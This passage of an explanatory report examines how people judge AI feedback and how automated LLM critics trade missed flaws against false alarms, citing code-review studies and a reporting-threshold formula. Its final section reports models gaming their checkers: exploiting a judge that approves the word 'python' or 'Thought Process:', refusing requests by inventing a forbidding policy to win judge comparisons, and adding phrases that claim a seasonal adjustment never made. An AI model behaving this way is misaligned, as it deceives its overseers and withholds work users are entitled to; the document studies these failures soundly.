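People's opinion of feedback also depends on who they think wrote it. Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025) removed this influence in *Teacher, peer, or AI?* by not telling 90 university students whether their feedback came from a teacher, another student or a language model. Students rated the teachers' feedback as less fair and harder to accept than the other two kinds, and were less willing to revise their work in response. Yet the teachers' feedback led to the greatest improvement in scientific argument and the formal quality of their work. The model's feedback led to the smallest improvement overall.

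This is the clearest case of people preferring feedback that helped them less. But it rests on small groups and one course, and the feedback differed in content as well as source, so it doesn't show that feedback works better because it is unpleasant. The teachers may have found more important problems. By contrast, *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) reports that learners learned a similar amount from AI and educator feedback, trusted the two about equally, and found the AI feedback more motivating.

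*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reviews several experiments that isolate the effect of a message's source by changing only its label. People rate an identical message as less empathic and less supportive when they believe an AI wrote it, and even suspecting that an AI was involved can reduce how supported they feel. In one study, people judged AI feedback less favourably after learning its source, especially on how genuine it seemed. These ratings mostly concern liking, so they don't show that a reader would reject a correct criticism of a percentage because an AI made it.

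People's guesses about who wrote feedback are weaker evidence of bias than their reactions to randomly assigned labels. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers rated a model's feedback as fairer, more useful and more acceptable when they mistook it for a person's. The mistake may have raised their opinion of the feedback, or they may have guessed that a person wrote it because it seemed good, which random labels would rule out.

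### Whether people accept the right criticisms

None of these experiments recorded whether people accepted each valid criticism and rejected each invalid one. The predictions in Lee's experiment were all made up. Yang and colleagues scored whole letters, and Naveed and Fain scored whole emails. The field experiment with students measured only how much their work improved.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined conflicts comes closest to testing whether people value accuracy, because the forum's verdict serves as a rough standard. Participants rated the response that contradicted the verdict higher for quality and trust. But that response always supported the participant, and the one that agreed with the verdict always blamed them, so people may have been rating support rather than accuracy. An experiment would also need correct praise and mistaken criticism to separate the two.

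In a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, the 2025 ICLR conference sent reviewers AI-generated suggestions about vague or unprofessional comments in reviews they had just finished. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the reviews changed afterwards, and that the revised ones were clearer and more informative. In surveys and interviews, reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgment of the paper. This selectiveness could be sensible, if models are better at spotting vagueness than at judging science, or it could be pride, and the number of revisions doesn't show which.

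An invented example shows why acceptance alone is a poor measure. Suppose a friendly summary makes a writer more willing to accept the objections in the harsh critique of the 100-passage report:

| Version of the critique | Correct objections accepted | False objections accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the summary | 15 of 19 | 15 of 38 | 1.07 |
| With the summary | 18 of 19 | 27 of 38 | 1.07 |

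The summary lowered the writer's threshold for accepting an objection without improving d′. With one point for each repaired flaw and minus half a point for each spoiled passage, as before, the writer gains 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 points without the summary and 18 − 13.5 = 4.5 with it. The friendlier critique would score higher on fairness and acceptance but lead to a worse report.

Researchers could test this by giving writers criticisms that experts have judged true or false, randomly varying their tone and label, and recording which ones each writer accepts.

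### Correcting for a known bias

Some users already look for bias in a model's feedback. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described presenting their own ideas as someone else's, submitting plans they knew to be bad, comparing several models, and noticing that answers reversed when they changed a question. Many then told the model to adopt a more critical persona. These methods are reasonable, but the posts don't show how well they work, and people who complain about sycophancy online are probably more alert to it than most.

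People can notice a bias and still fail to correct for it. In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*, Wilson and Brekke (1994) reviewed research on unwanted influences on people's judgments. They argued that a person can correct for such an influence only if they are aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and can adjust their judgment accordingly. If any of these conditions fails, the person may correct too little, too much or not at all.

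The experiments with AI suggest that the first condition often fails. Shoppers underestimated the influence of AI summaries. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants described the model as objective or fair about as often when it took their side as when it blamed them. The second condition is doubtful too, since people who enjoy a compliment have little reason to correct for it. The third is hard to meet without measurements. A user who knows that a model flatters authors still doesn't know whether its 8 out of 10 should be a 7 or a 5, and a guess could overcorrect.

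Telling people about a bias may not solve the first problem, and the best-known experiment on disclosure found that it can make matters worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students either estimate the value of coins in jars or advise the estimators. The advisers could examine the jars closely, while the estimators saw them only briefly from a distance. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate. Other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the researchers disclosed this to some of the estimators.

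| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest made the estimators more sceptical, and they discounted the advice by an extra $2.67. But the advisers had also raised their advice by $4.00, so the estimates went up. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers expected the estimators to discount their advice, and felt freer to exaggerate once the estimators had been warned.

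A label on a chatbot that says "this model tends to flatter" would not necessarily change the model's feedback, because a model that never sees the label can't respond to it. Readers still wouldn't know how much to discount the praise, since they would know the direction of the bias but not its size. If a user writes "I know you flatter people, so I will discount your praise," the model receives that statement as part of the prompt, and its effect on the feedback is unknown, as with other framings.

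A more promising remedy is to have people imagine that the evidence had favored the other side. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Without special instructions, people thought the study that supported their side was better done, and their views became more extreme. Asking them to be as objective as possible did not help. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite.

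The method can also reduce the influence of a first impression, which was strong in the product experiment. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after mentioning either a high or a low price. The two groups' valuations differed by about 1,000 marks, but by only about 350 among experts who first had to say what was wrong with the price. They knew enough about cars to find good counterarguments, and someone reading a critique outside their own field may find fewer. The reanalysis of the study with historical dates also suggests that contradicting one's own estimate helps less than it first appeared to.

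Neither experiment involved AI feedback, but the question that worked in the death penalty experiment is easy to adapt. When the library author reads that the comparison of July with January is worthless, they can ask, "Would I accept this objection if it were aimed at a proposal to keep the library closed?" If so, hurt feelings are a poor reason to reject it. When the author reads that the cost estimate is excellent, they can ask whether the same reasons would have seemed convincing in support of the opposite verdict. Asking these questions makes the author's standard more consistent without requiring an estimate of the model's bias. An author who knows the model's error rates can also calculate how far to trust each objection.

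## Choosing how readily an automated critic should object

Whoever sets up an automated critic can make it lenient or harsh, often by changing a sentence or two of its instructions. The best setting depends on what happens to its objections. A writer can check a mistaken objection for a minute and dismiss it, but if a pipeline rejects work automatically, people may never notice the mistake.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

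| What the pipeline does with an objection | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Shows it to a person | The flaw stays unless the person notices it | The person spends time checking and trusts later objections less |
| Blocks the work | Flawed work gets through | Sound work waits or never appears |
| Orders a model to revise the work | The flaw stays | The model may spoil sound work with nobody watching |
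| Uses it to train a model | The model earns a reward for flawed work | The model loses a reward for sound work |

Some products deliberately only show objections to people. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a tool that comments on proposed code changes but does not approve or block them.

### When an objection is worth reporting

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give an expression for weighing these costs, which they used in designing OpenAI's code reviewer:

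**value of reporting = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

Let *p* be the chance that the objection is right, *S* the cost saved by fixing the flaw now, *V* the cost of checking, and *F* the further cost of a false alarm, such as a needless change or a loss of trust. *V* has no probability attached because the reader has to check the objection whether or not it is right. Silence has a value of zero, so the critic should report an objection when *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* is positive. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*S* + *F*) > *V* + *F*, and therefore:

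***p* > (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*)**

Suppose that fixing a flaw now saves 60 minutes, checking an objection takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 15. The break-even probability is 20/75, or 27%. Changing one cost at a time moves it a long way:

| Case | *S* | *V* | *F* | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 5 | 15 | 27% |
| Serious flaw | 600 | 5 | 15 | 3% |
| Minor flaw | 20 | 5 | 15 | 57% |
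| Objection comes with evidence that is quick to check | 60 | 1 | 15 | 21% |
| Objection holds up a release | 60 | 5 | 120 | 69% |
| Typing error in a private note | 3 | 5 | 15 | Never worth reporting |

In the last case, checking costs more than the correction saves, so even a critic that is certainly right should stay silent.

The rule applies to each objection separately. In the harsh critique of the 100-passage report, 10 of the 14 objections shared by all three framings were right, as were 6 of the 18 shared by two and 3 of the 25 that no other framing produced. With the starting values, the objections shared by all three framings save a net 470 minutes and those shared by two save another 90, but the 25 unshared objections waste 275 minutes more than they save. The whole critique seems worth sending, because a third of its objections are right and it saves a net 285 minutes. Dropping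 the unshared objections raises the saving to 560 minutes.

The right cut-off would differ for another report. If each flaw wasted 20 minutes, only the 14 strongest objections would be worth reporting, and if each wasted 180 minutes, all 57 would be.

In practice *p* is hard to know, since a model's stated confidence can be unreliable. The consequences of objecting also change with use, because a reader who has seen ten false alarms may ignore the eleventh objection even if it is right.

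### Critics that catch more bugs also invent more

CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 in 2024, was an early critic with an adjustable readiness to object. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they made it. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF, with a second model predicting the ratings. To produce a final critique, a search compared 28 candidates and chose the one with the highest value of:

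**predicted rating + *m* × number of passages criticised**

A larger *m* favours longer critiques. The four settings they tried produced between two and five criticised passages on average.

Critics that caught more of the inserted bugs also reported more bugs that didn't exist. People who worked from CriticGPT's draft wrote critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They included invented bugs and trivial complaints less often than CriticGPT did, but more often than people working alone. These teams did better than CriticGPT could at any setting of *m*, so the people were adding judgment as well as making the critic stricter or more lenient.

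However, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug. This makes one of CriticGPT's most impressive results harder to interpret. The researchers ran it on answers that one person had rated "flawless" and, when it reported a problem, showed its critique to a second person. In 24% of these cases, the second person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much in only 6% of cases. CriticGPT probably found many real problems, but it also selected which answers were reviewed again and may have persuaded some reviewers to accept problems that weren't real.

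### A code reviewer built to raise few false alarms

OpenAI's later reviewer examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let it miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They can adjust this balance by instructing the reviewer to report anything from only "the most critical and certain breaking issues" to as many findings as possible.

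The reviewer also became better at telling good code from bad. When GPT-5 saw only the proposed change, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. It caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms when it could also read the rest of the code and run programs, and special training improved the reviewer further.

Developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on people's pull requests.

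Acting on a comment doesn't prove that it was valid. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described colleagues who introduced problems by following plausible but senseless AI comments. A change also doesn't prove that the developer fixed the flaw. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) gives the example of a program that should refuse zero and negative quantities. After a reviewer's comment, the developer makes it refuse negative quantities, but it still accepts zero. In Alenezi's simulated histories of 441 such concerns, a rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed was wrong for 72.9% of the versions that still had the problem. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in real projects.

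A developer can also ignore a correct comment for lack of time, so the true share of valid comments could be above or below 52.7%. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. That looks far better than 52.7%, but it measures something different. The same reviewer could produce both figures if engineers acted on about half its comments, marked less than 1% as wrong and ignored the rest. To estimate *p* for the reporting rule, experts would have to judge a random sample of all comments, including the ignored ones.

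Trębacz and colleagues want the checker used in training to be more sensitive than the one developers use. No person has to read the training checker's objections, so checking takes little effort and false alarms don't wear out anyone's patience. The training checker can also receive extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended. They accept an over-sensitive checker in training but warn that a model trained too hard to avoid its objections may become overly cautious or adopt a stilted style. They therefore train the reviewer for developers as a separate task.

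### Reviewers that reject correct work

A critic that catches nearly every flaw can still be of little use if it also rejects much correct work. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of circuit designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. One design in each pair was correct and the other had a bug, and the models judged each design separately. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

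The last column below shows how often an objection would be right if only 10% of designs had bugs, a rate chosen here for illustration:

| Model | Bugs missed | Correct designs rejected | Objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 17% |

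With the starting costs from the reporting rule, GPT-5.4's objections would barely be worth the time spent on them, and GPT-4.1's would waste time on average. GPT-4.1 objects much more readily than Claude Haiku 5.5 (a criterion of about −1.2 against +0.1) and is also worse at telling the designs apart (a d′ of about 1.9 against 3.9). Making GPT-4.1 require stronger evidence before it objects would therefore solve only part of the problem.

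The models rejected correct designs because they misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements, or objected to legal but less common code. They also rejected some buggy designs for the wrong reasons. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the designs with bugs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. A reviewer that rejects most things will reject most bad work by accident, so counting only its verdicts overstates how well it finds flaws.

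Asking a critic for more than a verdict can also affect how often it objects. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met their requirements. Asking for an explanation and a corrected program usually made the models reject more correct programs. On one set of problems, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 26.2% to 73.2%.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found a smaller problem. Under the original scoring, the newer models' false rejection rate rose from 14.9% to 20.3%, while that of the original five rose from 41.9% to 60.7%. Many of the newer models' rejections were right, because the programs had been wrongly labeled correct. The software for one set of problems never ran its tests, and 79 supposedly correct programs that passed a first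 audit later failed on valid inputs. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate rose from 3.7% to 5.9%. These figures may be slightly low, since Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected.

For 100 programs of which 10 have bugs, Farrag's corrected rates imply:

| Request | Bugs caught | Correct programs rejected | Proposed fixes that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
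| Verdict only | 9.9 | 3.3 | None requested |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 9.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 |

A pipeline that reads only verdicts gains almost nothing from the longer request and rejects two more correct programs. A developer may gain a lot, because if an explanation cuts the checking time from 20 minutes to 5 and the other times keep their starting values, the longer request saves about 440 minutes net and the shorter one about 280. These times are invented, and nobody has yet timed developers to replace them with real ones.

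### When a model acts on false objections

False objections are more dangerous when a model revises the work without a person checking them. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini could revise its answer once after a rejection.

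| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini detected the most errors when it reviewed itself, but gpt-oss-20b's review led to more repairs and no damage. The gain from gpt-oss-20b's review was statistically significant, but the gain from self-review and the difference between the two reviewers' final results were not. All reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have caused some unfair rejections.

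Gemini changed its answer after three of the 18 false objections to its own work, and all three answers became wrong. Each problem has a single right answer, so any change to a correct answer makes it wrong. Gemini limited the damage by keeping its answer after the other 15. Because there is no penalty for checking an objection here, the reporting rule gives a break-even probability of *F*/(*S* + *F*), where *S* is the share of valid objections that led to a repair (9 of 41, or 22%) and *F* is the share of false ones that led to damage (3 of 18, or 17%). The break-even is therefore 43%, and Gemini's objections were right 69% of the time. If Gemini had obeyed every false objection, the break-even would have risen to 82%, and its final score would have fallen to 43, below the 52 it reached with no review.

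Revising a program is less risky than revising a numerical answer, because many different programs can be correct. Even so, when Farrag ran the models' "fixes" to correct programs, 35 of 121 failed the tests or didn't run. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports on a pipeline in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third made the requested changes. Adding review and revision did not significantly change the average score.

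### Ways to reduce false objections

A simple remedy is to make the critic give its reasons before its verdict. Mahmud's standard request put the verdict first. Reversing the order and adding a step-by-step check raised the accuracy of three models that normally answered briefly by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly by reducing false rejections. Reversing the order alone gained about 8 points on average, while adding the step-by-step check after the verdict gained nothing. Under the standard request, models sometimes declared a design correct or buggy and then reasoned their way to the opposite conclusion. The longer request in Jin and Chen's study also put the verdict first, so their result doesn't show that explanations are harmful in general.

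Asking the same model repeatedly did not help. Mahmud took the majority of five answers from each of three models, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because all five answers agreed on over 93% of designs. Using a stronger model can help more. In Farrag's test with the original audited labels, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of correct programs when it had to explain and fix them, while Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%.

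A critic's proposed correction can also be used to test its objection. Jin and Chen's filter runs the original program and the critic's corrected version on the same inputs. It withdraws the objection if both versions behave identically, or if the corrected version fails where the original works. On one set of problems, this reduced the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3%. For Farrag's newer models, the rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the share of bugs they missed rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. Essays have no such automatic test, but a writer can ask the critic for a corrected sentence and drop the objection if the meaning is unchanged.

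Letting a critic run code doesn't ensure that it tests its objections. Farrag's coding agent could run code but still rejected 18.2% of correct programs on one set of problems, while the six models that couldn't run code rejected an average of 8.8%. In 168 of the 171 sessions where the agent used commands, it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that. The instructions should therefore require the critic to demonstrate the fault in the original work before proposing a change.

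### Training a model against a biased critic

A critic's errors have different effects when they become a training signal, because the model being trained can learn to cause or avoid them. Suppose a response earns 1 point if the critic approves it and 0 if the critic objects. Sound responses then earn 1 − *FA* on average and flawed ones 1 − *H*, where *H* and *FA* are the critic's hit and false-alarm rates. The advantage of being sound is the difference:

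**training signal = *H* − *FA***

If the critic's errors are random, a lower value mainly slows learning. At zero, the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to produce flawed work. On the 100-passage report, the flattering and harsh critics would give similar signals (0.45 and 0.475), both weaker than the neutral critic's.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and found that models often tolerate random errors well. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, one Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, close to the 76% it reached with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%. In another experiment, a checker that mostly missed flaws did somewhat more harm than one with the same *H* − *FA* that mostly raised false alarms. This gives some support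 to OpenAI's preference for a sensitive checker in training.

Predictable errors are much more harmful. In one experiment in the survey, the checker approved any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it solved 0.6% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. Another model, trained against an LLM judge, learned that the judge approved text that only sounded like the start of an argument, and 94% of the model's answers became just "Thought Process:". An approval error is most dangerous when the model can trigger it reliably, even if the error is rare at first.

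Predictable false alarms also train a model to avoid objections without fixing the underlying errors. Suppose a critic objects to every before-and-after comparison that doesn't mention the seasons. A model that writes library proposals could stop the objections by adding "after allowing for seasonal effects" to a comparison of July with January, without making any such allowance.

Another model may not detect the deception. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger one, then trained other models to score well with the small judges. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, those scores rose while the larger judge's eventually fell, which exposed the problem. When the small judges reasoned first, the larger judge's scores rose too, but the trained models had learned to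 refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. One of them, a small Llama model, used such tricks to win about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged by GPT-4.1.

Error rates measured before training can also become outdated as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Developers therefore need to keep checking new outputs against evidence not used in training, such as tests or human judgments.

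A writer who revises a report until one critic stops objecting runs a small version of the same risk, because some of the changes will fix flaws and others will only suit the critic's tastes. A knowledgeable reader who sees the report only at the end gives the writer a separate check, since the revisions weren't made to satisfy that reader.
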